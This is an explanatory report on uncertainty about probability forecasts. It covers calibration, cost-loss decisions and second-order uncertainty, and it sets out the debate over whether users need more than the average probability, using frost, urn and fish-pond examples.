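# When a single probability is not enough: ambiguity in forecasts and the formats proposed to show it

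## What a probability forecast says and how a user acts on it

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster gives for how likely an event is, such as a 20% chance of frost tonight or a 70% chance that a patient recovers. Weather services, doctors and economists issue such forecasts because users have to act before they know the outcome. The number expresses uncertainty about the event but not how sure the forecaster is of the number itself. One forecaster may base a 20% chance of frost on thousands of similar nights, while another may get the same figure by averaging a few models that disagree. Uncertainty about what the probability should be is called ambiguity. Economists, statisticians and meteorologists have long argued over whether users need to know about it and, if so, how forecasters should present it.

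### What the number means

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are yes and no, one number is enough to specify the distribution. A weather service often gets that number from an ensemble, which is many runs of a forecasting model with varied starting conditions or settings. If frost appears in 10 of 50 runs, the service can put the chance of frost at 20%.

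People do not always agree on what a probability forecast means. According to an explanation formerly on the UK Met Office's website, quoted in *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), an 80% chance of rain means that on about 80% of days with weather conditions like tomorrow's, you will get rain where you are. A dry day tomorrow does not make the forecast wrong. *Completing the Forecast* (National Research Council, 2006) describes a small study that asked people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a "30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where most people gave the meteorologists' meaning. In the European cities, the most common interpretation was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

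The Met Office's reading gives a way to test forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities agree with how often the events happen, so that frost follows about 20% of the forecasts of 20%. Judging calibration takes a record of many forecasts. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920, which sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, which is 23% and about right. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, which is 53% and a little too often, though with only 15 forecasts the gap could easily be luck.

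Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Where frost comes one night in thirty, a forecaster who gives 3.3% every night will be calibrated but will not help users choose which nights to worry about. A useful forecaster must also tell the riskier nights from the safer ones, an ability that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) call discrimination in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*.

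To grade both qualities at once, forecasters use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, a popular one, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.20 for exaggerating to 40%.

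### The cost-loss rule

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, set out the standard account of how a user should act on a probability. A user can pay a cost C for precautions against some event. If the user takes no precautions and the event happens, the user suffers a loss L. That gives four cases:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
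| Do not protect | L | 0 |

Protecting costs C whether or not the event occurs. Not protecting costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when pL is greater than C. Dividing by L gives the cost-loss rule, which is to protect when p exceeds C/L.

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the cost of precautions to the potential loss, so a user who risks thousands and a user who risks millions can share a threshold. A user whose precautions cost a tenth of the loss should act on any forecast above 10%, and one whose precautions cost half the loss should act only above 50%. At a forecast of 20%, only the first should act. The forecaster doesn't need to know either user's costs, which is a large part of the appeal of publishing a probability and leaving the decision to others.

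Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives an example with freezing days. Each day of a thirty-day month has a one-in-thirty chance of a freeze. An unprotected freeze costs 1, and protection costs 0.1 per day. A user who never protects loses 1 over the month on average, and a user who protects every day pays 3. With perfect forecasts, the average cost would fall to 0.1. Real forecasts are valuable to this user to the extent that they reduce the average cost from 1 towards 0.1.

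The cost-loss model is old, but researchers still use it. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) both use it to estimate the value of forecasts to users with different cost-loss ratios. Palmer and Richardson also connect the cost-loss model to the Brier score, citing a 1966 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. He showed that the value of a set of forecasts, averaged over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1, equals the Brier score rescaled against a forecast of the long-run frequency.

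The rule assumes that the user can put a number on the loss, even where the loss includes human suffering. It also assumes that the forecast is calibrated. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes a user who compares the stated probability directly with C/L, without knowing anything else about its reliability, as taking the forecast "at face value". Suppose frost follows 40% of a forecaster's 20% forecasts. A user with a C/L of 0.3 who takes the 20% at face value will leave the crop exposed on those nights, although protecting it would be cheaper on average.

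The rule is also based only on the average loss, while many users care more about avoiding a ruinous month. Stephenson shows that, with a moderately skilled forecasting system, the user in the freezing example gets the lowest average loss by accepting false alarms on 8% of the days without a freeze. To keep the worst plausible monthly losses as low as possible, the same user should accept false alarms on 23% of those days. So a user may have good reason to protect at probabilities below C/L even when everyone agrees on the exact probabilities. This caution comes from the size of the loss and is separate from caution about a doubtful probability, though the two are easy to confuse.

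### Uncertainty about the outcome and uncertainty about the probability

Judd (2018), in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models*, explains first-order uncertainty with an urn of red and black balls, an example that goes back to Jacob Bernoulli. Someone stirs the urn well, draws a ball and puts it back. Even if you know that 20 of the 100 balls are red, you cannot tell which colour will come next. But you do know that the chance of red is 20%, and further study cannot improve that forecast.

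Now suppose you do not know the share of red balls. You have watched ten draws and seen two reds, so your best estimate is again 20%. The next ball is as unpredictable as before, but now the 20% may also be wrong. The chance of exactly two reds in ten draws is 30% if the urn holds 20 red balls in a hundred, and it is still between 7% and 8% if the urn holds only 5 or as many as 45. Judd calls this further doubt second-order uncertainty. Ambiguity here means the same thing, uncertainty about the probability rather than about the outcome. Other writers draw much the same line with the words *aleatory*, for chance in the process, and *epistemic*, for gaps in what the forecaster knows.

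Another thousand draws would teach you nothing about the first urn's chance of red, but they would let you estimate the second urn's share of red quite closely and might move your forecast for that urn a long way from 20%.

Judd adds a third level, in which the forecaster has the wrong kind of model. If nobody stirs the urn between draws, for example, no fixed share of red balls describes the process correctly. Weather forecasters may face this problem too, since their models simplify the atmosphere.

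The best-known urn example in this literature comes from the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. EconPort's *Experimental discussion of the Ellsberg paradox* describes two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A player wins $100 for betting on the right colour. Many people would rather bet on the urn whose mixture they know, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

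A good record does not by itself show which kind of uncertainty lies behind a forecast. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives the example of a program that looks at a scan and predicts the share of doctors who would say that the patient needs a cast. Suppose the program predicts 50% for each scan in a large group, and half of the doctors' opinions across the group favor a cast. The program is perfectly calibrated on this group, but the doctors may be evenly split on every scan, or they may all favor a cast on half of the scans and all oppose it on the rest, with the program unable to tell the two halves apart.

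### Ranges for quantities and ranges for probabilities

Forecasters often publish ranges, but most of these have nothing to do with ambiguity. "Between 2 and 6 degrees" is a range for a quantity, the temperature, whereas "between 5% and 45%" is a range for the probability of an event. Because the two look alike, readers can easily mistake the first kind for an expression of the forecaster's doubt about the probabilities.

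If a forecast range of 2 to 6 degrees means that the overnight minimum has an 80% chance of falling within it, and the probabilities follow a bell curve, then the chance of a minimum below zero is about 0.5%. The temperature is uncertain, but the forecast still gives a single definite probability of frost.

The same holds for a forecast that gives the whole distribution of temperatures. Such a forecast amounts to a list of ordinary probability forecasts, one for every threshold, such as the chance of a minimum below zero, below one degree or below two. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the most popular score for these forecasts in meteorology, the continuous ranked probability score, is the Brier score added up over all those thresholds. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.3 can decide without seeing a probability, by asking for the temperature that the minimum has a 30% chance of falling below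 and protecting if that temperature is under zero.

A full forecast distribution, however detailed, is still a first-order forecast. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* that a model that produces one distribution captures the chance in the outcome but treats the distribution itself as certain. To express doubt about the distribution, a forecaster needs something more, such as several distributions or a distribution over distributions, which they call a second-order distribution.

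### Two forecasts of frost

A grower must decide in the evening whether to protect a crop from frost. Protection costs 30. If frost comes and the crop is unprotected, the grower loses 100. The cost-loss ratio is 30/100, so the rule is to protect when the chance of frost is above 30%.

The first forecaster has three models and regards them as equally credible. They give chances of frost of 5%, 10% and 45%. Each model may well produce a full distribution of temperatures. For example, three bell curves centred on 4.9, 3.8 and 0.4 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, would give those chances of a minimum below zero. Because the models give different probabilities, the forecaster faces ambiguity as well as ordinary uncertainty about the night. The average probability is the mean of the probabilities the forecaster thinks possible, each weighted by how credible it is. Here it is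 (5 + 10 + 45)/3 = 20%.

| Chance of frost | Average loss without protection | Cost of protection | Cheaper on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (first model) | 5 | 30 | Do not protect |
| 10% (second model) | 10 | 30 | Do not protect |
| 45% (third model) | 45 | 30 | Protect |
| 20% (average of the three) | 20 | 30 | Do not protect |

The second forecaster has a long and reliable record. Over thousands of nights, frost has followed about one in five of their 20% forecasts. Tonight they also say 20%.

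If both forecasters publish only one number, the grower sees the same 20% from each, and the cost-loss rule advises against covering the crop because 20% is below 30%. But the first forecaster considers three models equally credible, and one of them gives a probability above 30%, which would mean covering the crop. The rest of this report is about whether the grower should treat the two forecasts alike.

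## The argument that one probability can hide uncertainty about itself

The case for giving users more than one number has three premises:

1. A forecaster can be unsure which probability is right.
2. A single number does not show how unsure the forecaster is.
3. Some users would decide better if they knew.

The modest conclusion is that a single number can be insufficient for those users. The premises need to hold only for some forecasts and some users, but critics have disputed some part of each.

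### Where the doubt comes from

A probability can be uncertain because it comes from a short record, as with the urn after only ten draws. If frost came on 20% of similar nights, the standard error of that share (the typical size of its sampling error) is about 13 percentage points with 10 nights on record and about 1.3 points with 1,000.

A small ensemble has the same weakness, because its runs, called members, are only a sample of the weather the model could produce. Allen (2009), in *Ambiguity in Ensemble Forecasting*, simulated ensembles whose members came from exactly the right distribution. He resampled the members many times, recalculated the probability each time and took the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a measure of ambiguity. In his examples the gap was 17.8 percentage points with 30 members and 12.4 with 80.

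Real ensembles also have errors that more runs would not fix. Allen gives an example in which the correct forecast is a bell curve centred on 2.2 degrees with a standard deviation of 2.6, while the ensemble produces one centred on 2.8 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.8. The two curves look alike, but the chance of a temperature below zero is about 20% under the correct curve and 6% under the ensemble's.

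Forecasters can also disagree. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) gives the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Seven to ten days before the storm reached New York, the European weather centre's ensemble predicted the landfall very accurately, while the American ensemble predicted that the storm would go out to sea. A New Yorker who saw both forecasts could not have told from the spread of either ensemble which forecast to believe.

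Some events have no clear class of similar cases. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Another doctor might have given her a different figure by using a different group, perhaps one that also matched her age or family history. Both figures could be accurate for their groups, and neither group is obviously the right one for her.

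### Errors in a model's structure

Model error is the difference between how a forecasting model behaves and how the world behaves. It is harder to measure than sampling error because every run of a model shares it. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that even a tiny error in a model's equations can ruin its probabilities.

Their example is a fish pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A scientist believes that next week's fraction will be 4r(1 − r), but it will actually be 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × 3.2r(1 − 2r² + r³). For any r, the two results differ by at most 0.005 after one week.

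The pond is chaotic, so small differences in the starting value grow until they swamp the forecast. The scientist knows this and cannot count the fish exactly, so he runs his model from 1,024 starting values close to his measurement and counts how many end up in each of 32 equal ranges. These counts give him probabilities, as in a weather ensemble. Frigg and colleagues ran the same starting values through the true rule. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two weeks and four weeks. After eight weeks they did not overlap at all, so the scientist thought the true outcomes very unlikely. Frigg and colleagues then repeated the exercise from 2,048 random starting points. At eight weeks, the scientist's probabilities were in line with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases and were seriously misleading in almost half.

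Running many starting values accounts for the butterfly effect, the growth of small errors in the starting conditions, but it doesn't correct a wrong equation, since every run uses that equation. Frigg and colleagues call the problem of a wrong equation the hawkmoth effect, a name coined by Erica Thompson. The scientist's probabilities can be sharply peaked in the wrong place, and he can't detect this from the spread of his ensemble.

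Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to extend the point from ponds to weather and climate models. A system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its behavior only a little. Mathematicians have shown that this property is not typical of systems with many dimensions. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who takes probabilities from a nonlinear model should first show that the model is structurally stable. They concede that this step is a plausibility argument, not a proof.

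Nabergall and colleagues reply that a lack of structural stability means much less than this. A system lacks it if even one nearby model behaves in a qualitatively different way, and the difference need not be large. A model can therefore be structurally unstable and still forecast well for a very long time, as models of the solar system do. Nabergall and colleagues also consider the fish example contrived. They prove that one can mix a little of any function into the scientist's rule and keep the one-week error as small as one likes. Some of the resulting rules will give very different forecasts and others will stay close forever, but the example gives no reason to think that real modelers make the harmful kind of error. They add that, in practice, weather and climate modelers find that most small changes in structure do little harm.

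*Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) makes a related objection, that the case against climate models is an argument by analogy and that many climate models differ from the pond in ways that matter. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that all these criticisms fail. But Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, notes that the two sides agree on more than their bold claims suggest. Both accept that model error is a worry in some cases, and they differ mainly over how many. Nabergall and colleagues themselves say that for Hurricane Sandy, the difference between the models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting conditions. This agreement is enough to show that a forecaster can have good reason to doubt a model's probability. The stronger claim, that nearly all nonlinear models give misleading probabilities, would need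 evidence from the models themselves.

A forecaster might respond by running several models and weighting each by its credibility. Frigg and colleagues doubt that this captures the problem, because nobody can list all the possible models, there is no natural way to spread weights over them, and the models a forecaster does run may not include a correct one. If all three models in the frost example are wrong, giving each a weight of one third would understate the uncertainty.

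### Whether a probability can be unknown

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage would have objected to the phrase "which probability is right". For them, a probability is a person's degree of belief, shown by the bets that person is willing to make. De Finetti wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974) that "probability does not exist", meaning that it does not exist outside people's minds. On this view, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of frost is not estimating a hidden number, so the 20% cannot be wrong in the way that a measurement of a table's length can.

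Savage admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, but he could not find a precise way to express this. He was tempted to assign probabilities to probabilities, but this seemed to lead to an endless hierarchy, since one could be unsure of those second-level probabilities too.

De Finetti's own work shows that, for repeatable events, you can talk about an unknown probability without believing in objective chances. Suppose you think the order of draws from an urn doesn't matter, so that red-red-black is exactly as likely as black-red-red, and so on for series of any length. De Finetti proved that your beliefs must then look as if the urn had a fixed but unknown chance of red, with weights over its possible values. You are unsure about the long-run share of reds, which is an ordinary fact you could learn.

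Höltgen argues that no probability is free of someone's choices, not even the odds in a casino. A gambler who gives each number on a roulette wheel the same chance ignores the motion of the ball, which Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device in the 1960s to use for better predictions. But Höltgen thinks that forecasts can still succeed or fail. He calls a set of forecasts calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. If a forecaster gives 20% to fifty events and 60% to fifty others, the forecasts are calibrated if 40 of the events occur. When this holds separately for each group of cases in which a user has the same amount at stake, the user can work out the total gain or loss in advance. So a forecaster who rejects the idea of a true probability can still be unsure whether tonight's 20% belongs to a set of forecasts that will turn out calibrated.

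One-off events are harder because they have no long-run share to be unsure of. But a forecaster can still be unsure how far the probability would move with more evidence. Suppose one observer of the urn has seen 2 reds in 10 draws and another has seen 200 in 1,000, and both use the observed share as their forecast. If the next five balls are all red, the first observer's forecast rises from 20% to 47%, while the second's stays near 20%. De Finetti and Savage could both accept that these observers differ, although each started from a definite 20%.

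The premise that a forecaster can be unsure of a probability is true, but its meaning depends on the case. The forecaster may not know a long-run share, may doubt whether a method will be calibrated, or may hold a belief that a little evidence could change.

### What a single number leaves out

The argument that one number is not enough goes back at least to the American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *The Probability of Induction* (1878). He wrote that to express the proper state of our belief, "not one number but two are requisite". The first depends on the inferred probability, and the second on the amount of knowledge behind it. In Peirce's example of drawing from a bag, the second number hardly matters after many draws, but after a few it may matter more than the probability itself.

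The economist John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), between the probability of a conclusion and the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes thought people could compare the weights of two arguments only in a limited class of cases, so he did not propose publishing weight as a second number. He returned to the idea in his *General Theory* (1936). As *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out, he warned there against relying heavily on matters that are "very uncertain" and explained in a footnote that this did not mean "very improbable".

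Karl Popper turned the point into a paradox in an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Suppose you know nothing about a penny and give heads a probability of one half. You then receive a report of a huge number of tosses whose results fit a fair coin perfectly. Your probability for the next toss is still one half. If probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a belief, this ideal evidence has not changed how well supported your belief is, which Popper found absurd.

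The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) that the report changes other beliefs. If you at first considered every possible bias of the penny equally likely, you would have given ten heads in a row a chance of 1 in 11. After the report, you would give it about 1 in 1,000. Your original probabilities did reflect your doubt about the penny, but only in the chances you gave to several tosses together. The premise therefore holds for a forecaster who publishes only a probability of frost tonight, but publishing probabilities for every combination of events would reveal the doubt.

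Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, gives a modern version of the contrast. A statistician who has flipped a coin a hundred times gives heads a 50% chance. A pundit gives the same 50% to each side in a match between two obscure teams that have never met. One more flip would move the statistician's estimate by about half a point, while news of an injured player could move the pundit's much more. Lawson, who works on hazard forecasts, blames the rule that probabilities must sum to one for hiding this difference. The rule requires all belief to be assigned to outcomes, so none is left to represent "I don't know".

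A skill score describes a forecasting system as a whole, but the uncertainty about a probability can differ from one night to the next. Judd agrees, though, that a probability with a skill score gives a fuller picture than a probability alone. Allen used the typical errors of a 51-member ensemble's five-day temperature forecasts, after correcting its average biases, to work out which true probabilities might lie behind a forecast of 55%. Five random draws gave 47%, 51%, 52%, 70% and 79%. Over many draws the values centre on 55%, so the forecasts are right on average, but a user who sees only the 55% cannot tell how far off it might be today.

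### How knowing could help a user

Uncertainty about a probability matters to a user only if it can change a decision. Keynes himself was unsure how much importance to attach to the weight of evidence.

The difference between the two forecasts matters, for example, to a user who can wait or pay for more information. The grower in the frost example loses 20 on average by leaving the crop unprotected. Suppose the first forecaster could find out, for a fee, which of the three models is right tonight. The grower would then protect the crop only if the 45% model was right. The average loss would be (5 + 10 + 30)/3 = 15, so the information is worth up to 5. If the second forecaster's 20% already reflects everything anyone could learn about tonight, the grower should pay nothing for further study. A grower who sees only "20%" cannot tell whether to pay.

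Allen also tested whether estimates of ambiguity could help users with a secondary aim, such as avoiding repeated false alarms. Suppose the forecast is a little above a user's threshold for taking protective action, but the probability could plausibly lie below it. If the last warning was a false alarm, the user might choose not to protect this time. Reversing some decisions in this way cut repeat false alarms significantly without reducing the forecasts' overall value to the user. Some of this benefit is available without any estimate of ambiguity, because protecting and not protecting cost about the same on average when the forecast is close to the threshold.

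### Judd's betting argument

Judd starts from the principle that forecasters who believe their probabilities should be willing to take bets at those odds without expecting to go bankrupt. A forecaster who gives frost a 20% chance should be willing to sell a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if frost comes, and a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if it does not.

Now suppose that a client knows the true probability of each outcome. On average, a dollar spent on a ticket returns the true probability divided by the price. The two prices add up to one, and so do the two true probabilities. Unless the prices are exactly right, then, at least one ticket must cost less than it is worth, and the client will buy that one. If the first frost forecaster sells at 20 and 80 cents and the client knows which model is correct, the average gains are:

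| True chance of frost | Ticket the client buys | Average gain per $1 staked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No frost, at 80 cents | $0.19 |
| 10% | No frost, at 80 cents | $0.13 |
| 45% | Frost, at 20 cents | $1.25 |

A client who bets repeatedly can ruin the forecaster. Judd uses a strategy published by John Kelly in 1956, in which the client bets everything each time, split between the outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. If the true chance of frost is 45% every night and the price stays at 20 cents, the client's money typically grows by about 17% a night, or more than a hundredfold in thirty nights.

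Most of the forecaster's losses come from rare events priced too low. Suppose a forecaster charges 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if a 5% event happens. The client gains $4 on average for each dollar staked. If the forecaster makes an error of the same size near the middle of the scale, selling a 54% event for 50 cents, the client gains only 8 cents per dollar. Pricing a 1% event at 5 cents also loses the forecaster little, because the client has to bet against the event and gains about 4 cents per dollar. Judd argues that model error often leads forecasters to underestimate rare events.

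Judd's three levels of uncertainty expose the forecaster to different risks. If the forecaster knows the urn's share of red balls, no client can profit. If the forecaster has only estimated the share, a client with a better estimate can profit. With the unstirred urn, even the true share is the wrong price for some draws, and a client who knows how the balls settle can profit from that. Judd proposes charging prices that add up to more than one, with the excess showing how doubtful the model is. His calculations cover only the unknown parameter and assume the class of model is right.

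Most users do not want to beat the forecaster, and Judd also discusses them. For a grower, a bet on frost is insurance. At a price of 20 cents per dollar, the grower can pay 20 for tickets that pay 100 if frost destroys the crop. The grower then loses 20 with or without frost, which is less than the 30 it costs to protect the crop. If the true chance of frost is 45%, the forecaster who sold the tickets loses 25 on average. Real forecasters do not usually insure their users, so the grower bears the cost of the error.

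### What a better-informed bettor proves

It is less clear that losing to a better-informed client reveals a fault in the forecast, since anyone who takes bets will lose to someone who knows more. The second frost forecaster, with thousands of nights of reliable 20% forecasts, would also go bankrupt against a client whose better model picks out the one night in five when frost comes. The client's profits would prove that there was more to know, but the forecasts would still be calibrated, and a grower with nothing better could safely use them.

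A follower of de Finetti could add that bookmakers raise their prices because they fear informed customers, not because of how likely they think frost is. Frigg and colleagues quote the philosopher Jon Williamson, who accepts that people buy and sell bets at different rates in practice but still thinks that the rate at which a person would do both, if forced to, is a reasonable measure of belief. Frigg and colleagues disagree, arguing that someone who knows a model is imperfect has no good reason to offer the same rate for buying and selling.

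The client always picks the ticket that is too cheap, but a grower's losses depend on the weather, which isn't chosen to exploit the forecaster's errors. If the first forecaster's three models are each correct a third of the time, a grower who never protects on nights with a 20% forecast will lose 20 on average, as the forecast implies. The client's additional profits come from knowing which model is right each night. So Judd's argument shows that a forecaster who takes bets needs a margin for doubt, but not that every user of the forecast needs one.

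Frigg and colleagues partly answer this, because the bettors who ruin their forecaster have no special knowledge. In their example, the scientist opens a casino that takes bets on the fish population four weeks ahead, when his probabilities still look close to the true ones. Nine gamblers arrive with £1,000 each. Every round, each gambler bets a tenth of his money on outcomes that the house gives a probability in a certain range, such as between 1/16 and 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times their original money. Frigg and colleagues trace the casino's losses to long odds on outcomes that the true rule makes very likely. They repeated the game from 2,048 random starting points, giving the casino £1,000,000 each time, and every casino went bankrupt.

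Here the losses show that the forecasts were bad, because each gambler is in effect testing whether the house is calibrated in one range of probabilities, and a calibrated house would lose nothing on average. But a calibration record could reveal the same fault. If the pond kept returning to similar states, the scientist could compare his forecasts with the outcomes and correct them, and Frigg and colleagues accept that such repetition may help to separate good forecasts from bad ones. The argument is strongest for forecasts that nobody can check this way, such as those of the climate late this century, because there is no record to show how far off the probabilities are.

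## The reply that the average probability is enough

Judd's betting client profits by choosing when to bet. A grower who must decide now about tonight's frost, and can't find out more first, doesn't have that choice. Many statisticians and decision analysts have concluded that this grower should treat the two 20% forecasts alike, and they are right in this case.

### Why the spread drops out

Start with the forecaster who has three models. The grower does not know which model is right, so the average loss from leaving the crop unprotected is each model's average loss, weighted by the model's credibility:

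(1/3 × 0.05 × 100) + (1/3 × 0.10 × 100) + (1/3 × 0.45 × 100) = 20

The loss of 100 appears in every term, so you can take it outside the sum, which leaves the average probability, 0.20. If the forecaster gives weight wᵢ to probability pᵢ, the expected loss is Σwᵢpᵢ × L, where L is the loss and Σwᵢpᵢ is the average probability. The individual probabilities therefore affect the expected loss only through their average. The grower with the long-record forecast also expects to lose 20, so both growers compare 20 with the 30 that protection costs.

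The expected loss stays the same however wide the spread is, as long as the average probability does not change. Suppose a forecaster has two models, one giving a 100% chance of frost and the other 0%, with credibilities of 20% and 80% respectively. The expected loss is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0, which is again 20.

The average does matter, though, and relying on other summaries can lead to bad decisions. The three models' median probability is 10%. If protection cost 15, it would not be worth buying under two of the three models, but a grower who followed that majority would lose 20 on average to save 15.

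The result holds even if the grower is averse to risk. The grower can give each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it would be, and give a disastrous crop loss a very low one. The expected utility of leaving the crop unprotected is the average probability of frost times the utility of a frost, plus the remaining probability times the utility of a mild night. A greater fear of frost lowers the threshold for protecting the crop, but the grower still compares the average probability with that threshold.

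The average probability is also enough for a user who wants a guarantee rather than the best average result. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, describes a decision maker who chooses the action with the best result that is at least, say, 90% certain. With a 20% chance of frost, a grower cannot be 90% certain of avoiding the loss of 100 without protection, so this grower pays the 30 for it. The grower needs only the 20% to decide this, whichever forecaster it comes from.

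### Who has defended the reply

Besides his worry about an endless hierarchy, Savage had a simpler objection to probabilities of probabilities, which he credited to the statistician Max Woodbury. If a probability is itself uncertain, you can take its mean and use that as the ordinary probability of the event. The second level therefore still produces the single definite number it was meant to avoid.

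In *Uncertainty about Probability*, the decision analyst Ronald Howard (1988) treats a probability as a description of what someone knows. Being uncertain about a probability then means being uncertain about a "definitive number", which you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. He argues that logical consistency requires you to use the mean of your distribution for that number as the probability of a single event, not the median as some had suggested, and to use the mean in any decision you must make without further information.

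In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), the computer scientist Judea Pearl reaches the same conclusion by imagining a two-stage lottery. The first stage picks a probability at random, and the second uses it to decide the event. Someone who believes in this lottery will bet on a single event exactly like someone who believes in the equivalent one-stage lottery. If you have to bet on a coin minted in a gambler's basement, and have no idea which way it might be biased, you can only bet as though it were fair.

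Frisch and Baron (1988), in *Ambiguity and rationality*, define ambiguity as the experience of missing information relevant to a prediction. They think it can rationally affect choices for several reasons, but that it does not discredit expected utility as the standard for good decisions, because any such standard prescribes only the best decision given what one knows. Official guidance on terrorism, health and environmental risks urges analysts to describe their uncertainty about probabilities. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) objects that describing this uncertainty often has no value, and never has any when people must take final action on the information available now.

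Höltgen's defence does not depend on anyone's beliefs. In his example, a person loses 1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting caught in the rain without one. The expected losses are equal at a 25% chance of rain. If the forecasts are calibrated at each stated probability, carrying the umbrella above 25% gives a lower total loss over the forecast days than any other fixed threshold. That total depends on how many rainy days follow each forecast, not on how confident the forecaster is in each number.

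### What the reply assumes

The derivation needs four conditions:

1. The user makes one decision, and its result depends on one event.
2. The user prefers the action with the higher expected utility.
3. The forecaster has credible weights for the possible probabilities, and publishes their average.
4. The user has nothing more to learn before acting.

People who dislike ambiguity for its own sake reject the second condition, and a later section covers them. The rest of this section is about who might still need more than the average when that condition holds.

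The third condition is hard to meet. To get 20%, the forecaster had to give each model a weight of one third. If the 5% and 10% models split the remaining weight equally, the average rises above 30% when the 45% model has a weight of more than 60%, since 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 45 = 30. A forecaster who is unsure of the weights can still advise this grower with confidence if they are sure that the 45% model deserves less than 60%, but a forecaster who is unsure even of that has no average to offer.

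A forecaster also may not publish the average. One who reports a favourite model's probability instead might say 10%, and the reply does not justify that number. In Allen's simulated weather ensembles, combining the ambiguity with the ordinary uncertainty into one averaged probability improved users' decisions.

### Two nights instead of one

Suppose the grower faces two nights, the three models give the same chances for both, and whichever model is right tonight will also be right tomorrow. If the third model is right, the chance of frost on both nights is 0.45 × 0.45, or 20.25%. Under the other two it is 0.25% and 1%, so the average of the three is 7.2%. If the long-record forecaster's nights are independent, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

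| Frosts in two nights | Three models | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 64% |
| One | 25.7% | 32% |
| Two | 7.2% | 4% |

Both forecasters expect an average of 0.4 frosts, so a grower who loses 100 for each frost expects to lose 40 under either forecast. When losses simply add up, the expected loss depends only on the average number of frosts, so repetition alone does not refute the reply that the average probability is enough.

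Now suppose a grower could survive one lost crop, but a second loss would close the business, at an extra cost of 400. Frost equipment can be hired only for both nights together, for 60. With the three-model forecast, the expected loss without the equipment is 40 + 0.072 × 400, or about 69, so the grower should hire it. With the long-record forecast, the expected loss is 40 + 0.04 × 400 = 56, so the grower should not. The two forecasts lead to different decisions for any extra cost between about 280 and 500.

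The effect is much larger with more repetitions. In *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, Myers (1993) disputed the researcher Peter Cheeseman's claim that a single probability and a distribution over probabilities always lead to the same decision. Myers simulated a 100-trial game that scores +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. In one version, the chance of success is known to be 50%. In the other, it is 25% or 75%, each equally likely, and stays the same throughout. The average score is zero in both versions, but nearly all of the 10,000 simulated scores lie close to zero in the first, while in the second they form two clusters, around −50 and +50.

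If a score below −20 would ruin the player, the chance of ruin is under 2% when the probability is known and about 50% when it is not. If the player needs more than +20 to survive, those are the chances of survival. Myers therefore expects people maximising expected utility to avoid the uncertain version if they are comfortably placed and to choose it if they are already in trouble.

Myers also shows that this difference disappears if a new probability is chosen at random before every trial, instead of once for the whole run. The scores then look just like those of the known 50% game. For the frost forecast, it matters whether one model is right all week or a different one might be right each night. If the right model is chosen at random each night, the chance of two frosts goes back to 4%.

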